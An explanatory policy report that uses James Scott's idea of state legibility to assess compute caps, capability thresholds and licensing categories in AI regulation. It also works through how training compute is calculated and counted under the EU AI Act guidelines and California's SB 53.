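# Compute Caps, Capability Thresholds and Licensing Categories as Simplifications in AI Regimes

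## State simplifications and the measures used in AI rules

Governments and some AI companies use compute caps, capability thresholds and licensing categories to decide which AI systems need special treatment. A compute cap limits how much computation a developer may use to build a system. A capability threshold describes an ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, that triggers safeguards or a halt. A licensing category is a legal class of developer, model or activity with its own permissions and duties. The concern is the harm a system might do, but officials cannot measure that directly, so they use a proxy, something they can check that stands in for the danger.

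Governments have used proxies for centuries. The best-known study of the results is *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott. Scott uses "legibility" to mean how well officials at a distance can see, count and compare something. A state simplification is a standard measure or category that makes something legible by keeping only the features an administration needs. Two of the book's cases, one that went badly and one that mostly worked, show that its argument is narrower than its reputation as an attack on planning suggests.

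### The forest and the timber table

In the late eighteenth century, the rulers of Prussia and Saxony worried about a shortage of wood. Their foresters had been dividing each forest into roughly equal plots, one for every year of the growth cycle, and cutting one plot a year. The plots yielded different amounts of wood, so nobody could forecast the revenue.

Johann Gottlieb Beckmann tried a more exact method. He chose a sample plot that resembled the forest as a whole and sent assistants across it side by side, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size class of tree. They marked every tree with the nail for its class, then subtracted the nails left over from the number they had started with to get the number of trees in each class. Mathematicians used the geometry of the cone to calculate how much saleable wood a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) of each class contained, and checked their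 figures against real trees. Multiplying the count in each class by the volume of its standard tree and adding up the classes gave the total for the plot, which could be scaled up to the whole forest. Multiplying that volume by the price of timber gave the revenue.

This was an achievement as a description, but it left out nearly everything the people living nearby used the forest for, including fodder, thatch, fruit, kindling, resin and medicines.

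The foresters then changed the forest to suit the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species (often to one, the Norway spruce) and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Crews with little training could manage such a forest from written rules, and merchants liked the uniform logs. The first crop did so well that German methods became the world standard. Peasants immediately lost their grazing and much else, but timber losses took far longer to appear because a crop could need eighty years to mature. They became obvious only after foresters had planted the second rotation (cycle of planting and felling). An account that Scott quotes puts the fall in production at 20 to 30 percent. Scott explains that the first spruces had lived off soil built up by the old mixed forest. With the litter and dead wood gone, nothing rebuilt that soil, and the uniform stands were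 vulnerable to storms and pests.

Later forestry research supports only part of this. Julian Evans's 1997 review, *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, concluded that much of the Saxon decline, first reported in 1923, came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites. It found few proven cases of widespread decline anywhere. In Britain, most second crops grew as well as the first or better. In South Australia, second crops of radiata pine yielded about 30 percent less, but researchers traced the loss to careless clearing and weeds, and better practice eliminated it. Evans's later review, *Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations*, reaches much the same conclusion but warns that the data are thin because foresters rarely keep records from one rotation to the next.

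The forestry case is therefore weaker evidence that simplified systems collapse than its fame suggests. It is better evidence about administration. People who manage a forest by its timber yield can be expected to make mistakes such as planting the most profitable tree on the wrong soil. The Australian foresters could repair the damage because somebody had compared the second crop with the first and then inspected the ground.

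### Weights, measures and land registers

Units of measurement in old-regime France varied from place to place, and sometimes with who was trading. A lord who controlled the local bushel could raise a rent in grain by requiring heaped bushels instead of level ones, while the number of bushels stayed the same. This variation made it hard for the crown to know what a district could pay, and local elites deliberately kept it uninformed. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott describes how officials consequently asked for too much and provoked flight or revolt, or asked for too little and lost revenue.

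The revolutionary government adopted the metric system in 1795, but old units survived in everyday trade for decades, and metric ones became compulsory only in 1840. Surveyors meanwhile standardised land records. A cadastral survey (a map of numbered plots tied to a register of owners and areas) let a tax official assess a village without relying on a local go-between. Customary rights, such as grazing on a neighbour's stubble after harvest, fitted badly into a register with one owner per plot, and the register was out of date as soon as land changed hands. But people far from any tax office also came to rely on these standards. The economist Donald Boudreaux, replying to Scott's essay, argued that common standards let strangers do business over long distances.

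This went better than the forest partly because a kilogram of grain directly measures what buyer and seller both care about, the amount of grain. Compute is also a physical quantity that anyone with the right records can count, but it matters to a safety rule only as a proxy, because people are not worried about the arithmetic itself.

Scott did not think illegibility was a good in itself. The same essay describes a road in Connecticut between Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, which suits both. But several nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an injured driver who gives that name to an ambulance dispatcher may bleed to death before the ambulance finds the right one. The state avoids this confusion by calling the road Route 77. Another reply to Scott, the economist Brad DeLong's *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), points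 out that a tenant in the late Roman empire whose landlord kept armed men to beat those who displeased him was not free just because the emperor could not see into the countryside.

### The four conditions for disaster

The worst cases in Scott's book, including Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers, required four conditions together. The first was the administrative ordering of nature and society through simplifications like those described above. The second was what Scott calls high modernism, a strong confidence that experts can redesign society from these simplifications. The third was an authoritarian state willing and able to force the design on people, and the fourth was a civil society too weak to resist. Ordinary governments regularly meet the first condition, through censuses and land registers, without causing disaster.

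Scott argues that high modernists go wrong because they discount *metis*, a Greek word he uses for practical knowledge that comes from experience and that no standard measure records. Some writers have applied this argument to AI systems themselves. In *The slovenly wilderness*, the critic Rob Horning argues that AI companies are now the high modernists because they promise that a model can replace the situated knowledge of the people it serves. In the separate argument about AI rules, officials have the simplified picture and the companies have the practical knowledge.

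A law that makes developers file reports, in a country with courts, elections and well-funded lobbies, meets only the first of the four conditions. A treaty that stopped all large training runs and enforced the ban by inspection would come closer, and it would need a good deal of coercion and faith in a numerical threshold. But the companies and states under it would be nothing like Scott's peasants, because they are rich and know far more about the technology than their inspectors do. A passage in Scott's 2010 essay fits this situation better than the famous disasters do. It describes an outsider with no independent source of information who has to hire a local guide and can be misled by him.

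The political theorist Jacob Levy pointed out in *Letters Department* (2010) that Scott's planners respond to their ignorance by reshaping society to make it more knowable, and that they often learn much of what they need. An AI rule that requires developers to record their computing use in a standard form is a small example.

### What officials can see of an AI system

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. At first the numbers are arbitrary and the output is nonsense. To train a language model, the developer has it predict each next word in a text. Software compares the prediction with the real word and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of words, the model predicts well and has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason. A further stage,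 post-training, uses scored tasks and examples of good answers to shape how the model behaves and extend what it can do.

Developers find out what a model can do largely by trying it, because nobody programs its abilities one by one and nobody can yet get a full list of them from its parameters. AI rules therefore need proxies.

Each of those small shifts takes arithmetic. A single addition or multiplication in this arithmetic is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over the whole process is the model's training compute. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 of them. Developers therefore run tens of thousands of chips at once, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town.

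*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Officials can detect it, because the chips and power used in training are hard to hide. They can deny people access to it, since sellers can withhold chips, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. They can quantify it. And very few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so officials have few companies to monitor. Compute also has some connection with what a model can do. Researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as compute rises. The argument for using compute as a proxy for danger depends on how closely danger is related to better text prediction.

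Officials can also count chips, whether or not anyone is using them to train a model. They can read test scores, which are more closely related to the danger but depend on who wrote the test and how hard the testers tried. They can look up a company's revenue or headcount, which are already in its accounts but are a poor guide to any particular model. They mostly cannot see the practical knowledge inside the laboratory, such as which training trick made the chips twice as useful or what odd behaviour an engineer noticed last week.

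AI rules combine these observables. A compute threshold triggers duties, such as reporting or testing, for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, whereas a compute cap forbids exceeding that amount. A capability threshold usually relies on test scores. Licensing categories can use any of the observables, including company size, as well as legal facts such as what a product is for.

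### Dean Ball's use of Scott

The comparison between AI rules and the state simplifications Scott describes is already part of the policy debate. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in April 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that governments needed to make generative AI legible after it took them by surprise in 2022, and that western policymakers quickly settled on compute thresholds as the way to do so. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on general-purpose models above 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models that work on DNA or RNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act adds duties at 10^25 operations.

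Ball credits Scott with the idea and reads him as saying that legibility is neither good nor bad, just something states do. That reading is a little generous to the state, since Scott presents the forest as a cautionary tale. Ball's own objection is economic. American banking law treats banks differently according to their size, which causes distortions, but banks generally still want to grow. Developers, by contrast, would try to use less compute even without a rule because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

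This is a good argument against relying on compute alone, but a weaker one against simplification, because Ball's alternatives include technical standards for evaluating models and testing their safety, which are also simplifications. Ball would also keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs. Ball disagrees with defenders of thresholds about which measures to use and how much regulation they should trigger.

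### Gaming, ageing and blindness

Three kinds of failure recur in the historical cases, and each has a counterpart in AI.

French peasants gamed a tax on doors and windows that dates from the 1790s. Assessors estimated the size of a house by walking round it and counting the openings, so peasants built houses with as few openings as possible. The state recovered the revenue by raising the rate per window, but Scott writes that the harm to rural health lasted more than a century. An AI developer can likewise plan a training run to finish just below a threshold. Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target.

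A measure can also become outdated without anyone trying to cheat. The land register became outdated whenever a field was sold, and compute thresholds become outdated as research reduces the compute needed to reach a given ability. Heim and colleagues accept this but argue that the most capable models will probably still come from the few developers who spend the most, as long as extra compute keeps improving models. How reassuring this is depends on whether the concern is the most advanced model in the world or any model that can do a particular dangerous thing. Ball thinks outdated thresholds leave officials with a bad choice between raising the number and keeping it.

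Measuring something more accurately does not reveal what the measure leaves out. A Saxon forester could have counted his timber perfectly every year and learned nothing about the soil until the second crop of trees grew poorly. The standard example in AI is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which surpassed human experts at that task with less than 10^23 operations of training. Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this was about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 had used. AlphaFold 2 is a scientific tool, but a dangerous specialised model could need just as little compute. A general compute limit low enough to catch such a model would also catch many harmless ones.

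## Choosing what to measure

Regulators who need a proxy for danger usually have to trade accuracy against convenience. The best evidence on whether a model can help somebody make a weapon comes from long, expensive tests of the finished model. A count of the operations used in training is available before training starts and costs almost nothing, but it is only loosely related to that ability.

### Five tests and seven candidates

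A useful measure should pass five tests. Officials should be able to know its value before any harm occurs. Outsiders should be able to check it, and developers should be able to report it cheaply. It should rise and fall with the risk. Finally, it should be hard for a developer to change the measure without also changing the risk, because otherwise developers could comply with the rule without reducing the danger.

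These tests follow *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI that defends compute as a regulatory measure. The paper adds a sixth test, that the measure should rise with development costs, so that the rule spares universities and small firms. It also gives preliminary ratings to eleven candidate measures, and the table uses its ratings for training compute and number of users. It does not rate chips, spending or company revenue, and it puts benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests in one category. The ratings in those rows are therefore this report's judgements, based on how each measure works.

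| Measure | Known before harm? | Can outsiders check it? | Cheap to report? | Tracks risk? | Hard to change alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training | Yes, from chip usage records | Yes | Medium | Yes, for a given training method |
| Chips owned | Yes, before training | Yes, by counting them | Yes | Low to medium | No, developers can rent |
| Spending on the model | Roughly, before training | Partly, from accounts | Yes | Low to medium | Partly, since prices vary |
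| Company revenue | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Yes | Low | Partly |
| Benchmark scores | Only after training | Partly | Fairly | Medium | No |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Only after training | With difficulty | No | Medium to high | Partly |
| Number of users | Mostly after release | Partly | Yes | High for accidents, low for theft | Yes |

Chip ownership shows what a company could train, but the owner may use most of its chips to run finished models. A fixed spending threshold would allow more computation over time, because the same money buys about twice as much every two years or so. Spending can still be useful as a second condition. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo and colleagues, gives the example of California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which would have covered a model above 10^26 operations only if that computation cost more than $100 million.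 The cost condition would have kept small developers from gradually coming under the law as chips got cheaper. A revenue threshold would miss a company that has no sales but trains a dangerous model.

Benchmarks are standard sets of questions that produce a score. These scores have limits as a measure, though they look more informative than a count of operations. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal steps, whereas each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Developers can also train on questions like those in the test, or choose the test that suits them.

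Dangerous-capability tests come closest to measuring the harm itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without access to the model, and the testers compare their success rates. No regulator could demand such a test for every model. A model may also have abilities that testers fail to find.

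### The case for training compute

Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and do not claim it is the most accurate measure. They connect compute to risk in three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to bring more capabilities. More capable models tend to be riskier, because bad actors can do more with them and more people come to depend on them. All three relationships are loose. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, some abilities seem to appear abruptly, and the risk from any ability depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

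Training compute does better on the other tests. A large training run costs millions of dollars, so developers calculate the compute in advance to plan their budgets. The company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. With a given training method, using less compute produces a weaker model, but a developer can lower a benchmark score without weakening the model by making it do badly on the benchmark.

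They therefore want compute to work as a first filter. A model that exceeds the compute threshold comes to the regulator's attention and must be tested, and the results determine which safeguards it needs. In general, they think crude measures should trigger cheap duties that the regulator can later lift, while costly and final decisions should wait for better evidence. Other regulators work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site in detail.

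The four physical advantages that Heim, Anderljung and Belfield listed strengthen part of this case. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call them detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration, and add detail on each. Large clusters are detectable partly because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. But an owner could still put one underground, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing. Chips are easier to withhold than algorithms, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Chip speeds can also be measured, while nobody has a comparable measure of research talent. A single manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced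 AI chips.

These properties help compute pass the tests of advance notice, outside checking and easy reporting. They also let a government enforce a limit by withholding chips, while it has no comparable way to enforce a limit on benchmark scores. But they don't make compute a more accurate measure of danger, and critics focus on its accuracy.

### The objections from Hooker and Cohere

Heim and Koessler answer one critique by name, Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker led the research lab at Cohere, a language model developer, at the time. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes the same case more briefly for policymakers.

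Hooker first objects that the link between compute and risk is too weak to justify a threshold. Scaling laws have reliably predicted only how well a model will guess the next words of a text, and particular abilities are much harder to forecast. Code-writing has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically, and researchers often fit their curves to fewer than a hundred models. Hooker concludes that nobody can say how much compute it will take for a dangerous ability to appear.

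Data quality also matters, because developers who remove duplicates and poor material from the training text can get the same performance from a smaller model or a shorter run. The essay's most striking evidence is a public leaderboard on which the best scores for models with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker than they look because compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one.

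Hooker's point about later optimisation is harder to dismiss. Besides post-training, developers let models reason in steps, use software tools and look things up, and they train small models on the output of large ones. Hooker cites an estimate that such methods can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the original training compute would, although they add little or nothing to the official count. A new architecture (the basic design of the network) could completely change the relationship between compute and capability, as the transformer did for language models after 2017.

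Cohere's paper adds that capability is not the same as risk. It compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by wattage, when the same wattage might power a refrigerator or flow through a dangling live wire. A model that searches a historical archive can do less damage than a similar one that summarises hospital notes. Two models with equal compute also differ in risk if only one has had safety training.

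Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with an index of several measures and give extra scrutiny to roughly the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year. That would keep the regulator's workload steady. But an index that includes test scores cannot be calculated until the model exists, and a developer could not know beforehand where a model would rank. The proposal would therefore lack the advance notice that makes compute an attractive measure.

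### How well compute predicts capability

Both sides relied heavily on examples. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide better evidence, from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They matched each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and fitted this equation:

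ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β · log₁₀(compute) + release period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, and the remainder is specific to the model. They estimated β at 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise y from 50 percent to about 69 percent if nothing else changed.

Compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores across all the models, and about 45 percent among ten major developers. Other factors therefore accounted for more than half of the variation in both cases, which supports Hooker's argument.

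The results at the frontier support Heim and Koessler more. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first year of the data, scored 30 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last nine months, scored 85 percent with about 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of Llama 2's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute. This fits the claim in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. The percentages warrant some caution because they describe only two models and OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. The researchers used an outsider's estimate, though compute remained the main driver of frontier progress when they excluded all models with such estimates. Extra compute also improved performance less among the major developers' larger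 models, where β was only 0.47, compared with 1.10 among their smaller ones.

For a regulator setting a compute threshold, the spread in efficiency between models matters more than the average. After allowing for release date, Mertens and colleagues found that a major developer's more efficient models (at the 90th percentile) got 41 times as much out of each unit of compute as its less efficient ones (at the 10th). The European Union's threshold and the one in President Biden's order differ by only a factor of ten, so two models from the same company could get the same exam score with one above both thresholds and the other below both. On a test of difficult mathematics, the gap in efficiency was 186-fold. Mathematics is different from making weapons, but regulators also worry about specific abilities, and compute may be a poorer guide to those than to general knowledge.

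The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which do extra computation to work through a problem before answering. When the researchers added ten of them, compute remained the largest factor in frontier progress but explained less of it.

### How far the filter reply goes

The filter reply works well for harmless models that exceed the threshold. If compute triggers only a notification and some tests, the developer of a large model that turns out to be weak or well behaved spends time and money, but the model is not banned. The EU's AI Act lets developers argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. Heim and Koessler also accept most of Cohere's point about context. They want rules on uses such as hiring to apply regardless of compute, and think most AI rules should not depend on it. The main worry is that the filter will catch too many models to save anyone work. *Trends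 in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

A compute threshold works badly for dangerous models that fall below it, because the regulator never looks at them. Better data and training on larger models' output both make such models possible. Heim and Koessler reply that other laws cover some specialised models, and that regulators can set the threshold about ten times lower to leave a margin for later improvements. They also treat efficiency gains as ordinary progress, not evasion. That distinction matters for deciding whom to punish, but a model that reaches a dangerous ability with a tenth of the compute is equally dangerous either way.

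Optimisation after pretraining (the main training run on a large body of text) has become a bigger problem since they wrote. They recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total. They also expected later improvements to be incremental and unlikely to lift a model past several generations of larger ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, whose gains come largely after pretraining. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a user may make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it by using more compute to run it. This has limits, since an older model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal running compute. But a threshold that included running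 compute would depend on what each user did with the model, which the developer cannot report before training.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review, reports that most proposals for international agreements would also use a training compute threshold, and describes such thresholds as an initial filter. That reasoning does not apply to a compute cap. A cap has no second stage to correct the first stage's errors, and a ban on training is about as burdensome and final as a rule can be, so Heim and Koessler's own principle counts against basing a cap on a crude measure.

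Supporters of a cap need a different argument. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes pausing frontier AI development, argues that testers can look only for dangers somebody has thought of, so a model might pass every test and still fail catastrophically in a new way. If that is right, the tests that follow Heim and Koessler's compute filter are also less protective than they hope. But the argument does not show how much compute makes a model dangerous.

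## Counting the compute in a training run

A developer has to calculate a model's training compute and decide which work counts toward the total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two methods for doing this under the EU's AI Act and list what to include. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has a single sentence on what the total must include.

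### The two formulas

One method starts from the model's design. Developers break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes roughly 2 operations per parameter. The software then works backwards through the network to find out how to shift each parameter. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this backward pass costs about twice as much. For every layer, the software has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each calculation takes about as much work as the forward pass. That makes 6 operations per parameter per token:

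training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token counts every time the model processes it. One model in the Commission's examples processed the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which comes to about 10 trillion tokens.

The formula leaves out the arithmetic that relates each token to the others in a passage, which grows with the passage's length, but this usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 by a detailed count.

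The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second listed on the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach, which is well below 100 percent because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the research group's database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent. To confirm a customer's total this way, a cloud company would still need a figure for utilisation.

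### One run counted both ways

For a hypothetical model with 110 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the first formula gives 6 × (1.1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^24 operations, which is 1 percent below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Suppose the developer trained it on 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 36 days, or 3.11 million seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that developers commonly use. At 40 percent utilisation, the second formula gives 8,000 × (3.11 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 9.8 × 10^24 operations.

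If only the utilisation changes, the total is 7.4 × 10^24 at 30 percent and 1.2 × 10^25 at 50 percent. At 41 percent the model is already over the threshold. Somebody who knows exactly how many chips ran and for how long, but only that utilisation was "about 40 percent", cannot tell whether the model is over the threshold.

Real pairs of estimates agree less closely than this one. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They wanted developers to report both figures, partly because a large gap could reveal undercounting. But agreement can be weak evidence that the count is right, because developers often calculate utilisation by comparing the tokens they process per second with the most their chips could process. That maximum depends on the number of operations per token in the first formula, so the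 second formula returns the same answer as the first. An inspector who wants an independent check needs readings from the chips themselves.

The Commission decided not to require both. A developer may use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30 percent, and must document its assumptions. For the invented model, 30 percent either way gives a range from 6.9 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. SB 53 sets no margin. A 30 percent error does little harm when the threshold only triggers a closer look, because a model slightly below the threshold is about as capable as one slightly above it. A compute cap with serious penalties would also need a rule on who gets the benefit of the doubt.

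### What belongs in the total

The Commission's general rule, which applies to the 10^25 threshold, is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For the lower 10^23 threshold, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, they count only the compute that directly updates the parameters. The same model can therefore have two different training compute totals under the same guidelines.

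| Type of work | Commission's guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning: training on scored attempts at tasks | Include the updates; leave out training a separate scoring model | Include |
| Synthetic data: text generated by a model for training | Include, with discarded samples, unless the data is public | No rule |
| Failed and exploratory runs | Leave out if they helped only by teaching people something | No rule |
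| Fine-tuning: further training of a finished model | Include the developer's own; a separate one-third rule covers other firms | Include, together with the original run |
| Distillation: training a small model to imitate a larger one | Leave out the larger model's training | No rule |
| Number precision: how many digits each number keeps | Every operation counts the same | Integer and floating-point operations count, with no weighting |
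| Mixture-of-experts: a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token | No specific rule, but the general method counts operations performed | No rule |

The gaps in the Californian column are not necessarily exclusions. Under the law, the total "shall include" the original training run and later modifications, so one could argue that it also includes other work.

### Generated data and scored attempts

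These rules can change the total a lot when a developer uses synthetic data. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. It counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed them to find the 10. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter, while training on it takes 6. If the samples are equally long and the same model is used for generation and training, generation takes 200 units of compute for every 60 units of training.

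Erben and colleagues had advised leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse. They argued that counting it treats a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys the same data elsewhere. The objection is reasonable, but the AI Act's recitals name synthetic data generation as part of the total, so the Commission had little freedom to exclude it. The Commission did exempt public synthetic data, which developers may be unable to tell apart from other public text.

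Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. Both sets of rules cover the parameter updates, but the model also has to produce the attempts it learns from, which can take most of the compute. For AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, Erben and colleagues estimate that the search behind each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on that move took about 10^11. The Commission's general rule seems to cover such attempts, although the guidelines do not name them.

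These amounts are large enough to matter near a threshold. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 percent as much compute as pretraining. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Either addition would raise the invented model's compute from 9.9 × 10^24 to about 1.2 × 10^25.

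The same article questions whether operations from different training stages should simply be added together. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science, while GPT-4o, probably the model it was built from, scored 48 percent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Some of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the training. Still, each operation of reinforcement learning improved ability more here than another operation of pretraining would have. The rules give both the same weight, and no one has a reliable set of weights to use instead.

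### Work that leaves no direct trace in the model

Developers test many ideas on smaller models before a large run, and some large runs fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* recommends leaving out discarded versions because the final model does not explicitly contain anything from them. The Commission reaches a similar result by exempting compute that helped "only through lessons learnt by humans". This wording will become awkward to apply as AI systems do more of the research, because no human learns the lesson when software runs the experiments and applies the best settings itself.

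Both organisations also leave out recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. Recalculating all of them adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6, without improving the model. The hardware formula includes this work if utilisation covers everything the chips did, but the formula based on parameters and tokens never does. Full recomputation would raise the invented model's total to 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so a developer using hardware records has to subtract the recomputation before comparing the total with the threshold.

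### Models made from other models

Most of the compute behind a distilled model may have gone into training the larger model it was distilled from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of the larger BERT model with 3 percent of BERT's training compute. There is a good argument for excluding the larger model's training from the count. A company may distil dozens of small models from one large one, and counting the large one every time would put models small enough for a phone above the threshold. But excluding it makes a distilled model's compute total a poor guide to its ability.

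The Commission takes a stricter view of merging, in which a developer combines the parameters of several trained models into one, and adds up the compute used to train all of them. Erben and colleagues discuss a mixture-of-experts model built from ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations. They would count only the compute of the largest, giving 10^25, because merging rarely adds much ability. The Commission's rule gives 10^26.

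The total for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model depends on which parameters go into the formula. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for any one token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 600 billion gives 5.4 × 10^25, 15 times as much and well over the EU threshold. Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues both count active parameters, which is clearly right if the aim is to count the arithmetic the chips performed. The Commission's short formula uses total parameters, but the guidelines offer it only for some dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

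California's SB 53 counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward a model's total compute, so a lightly modified version of a model above 10^26 operations is still a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A small firm that fine-tunes another company's very large model therefore appears to fall outside the law, even though its model meets the definition of a frontier model.

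### Numbers with fewer digits

Halving the number of bits in each number typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second, so a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can perform twice as many operations with the same chips in the same time. Its total then doubles under both sets of rules. This is defensible because at these precisions a model's performance depends mostly on how many operations were used to train it. The hardware formula requires the chip's peak speed for the format used in the run, and using the 16-bit figure for an 8-bit run would halve the result.

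The convention of counting every operation equally is harder to justify at very low precision. Some experimental models restrict most of their parameters to one-bit values and replace multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the usual formula could fall to about 0.16 for such models. They get this figure by comparing the energy each kind of operation uses, although elsewhere in the same study they recommend counting every operation equally. For these models, the choice of convention changes the total by a factor of 38.

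The EU AI Act counts only floating-point operations, while the Californian law also counts integer operations. In the essay *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim advised the EU to write just "operations" so that the threshold would not depend on which kind of arithmetic developers chose.

### Why outside estimates are so uncertain

Developers publish their compute totals less often than they used to, so researchers and journalists rely heavily on Epoch AI's database. If the developer has published a total, Epoch AI uses it. If not, its staff count operations from the model's design, or multiply the hardware figures together when they know too little about the design. When the design and the hardware figures are both secret, they can estimate compute from benchmark scores. They fit a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark for models with known training compute, then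 read off how much compute would normally produce the scores of the model in question.

Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three labels for its 90 percent confidence range. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it depends on second-hand reports of the model's hardware and training time. A speculative estimate of 2 × 10^25 has a range of 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26, which includes both the European and the Californian thresholds. Even with a confident estimate of 5 × 10^24, the model could still be above 10^25.

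Estimates from test scores also tend to overstate the compute used by developers with unusually efficient methods, who get high scores from little compute. The same problem limits one of the checks that Erben and colleagues propose, which is to investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency among a single major developer's models, so a regulator would have to investigate many honest reports to find a false one.

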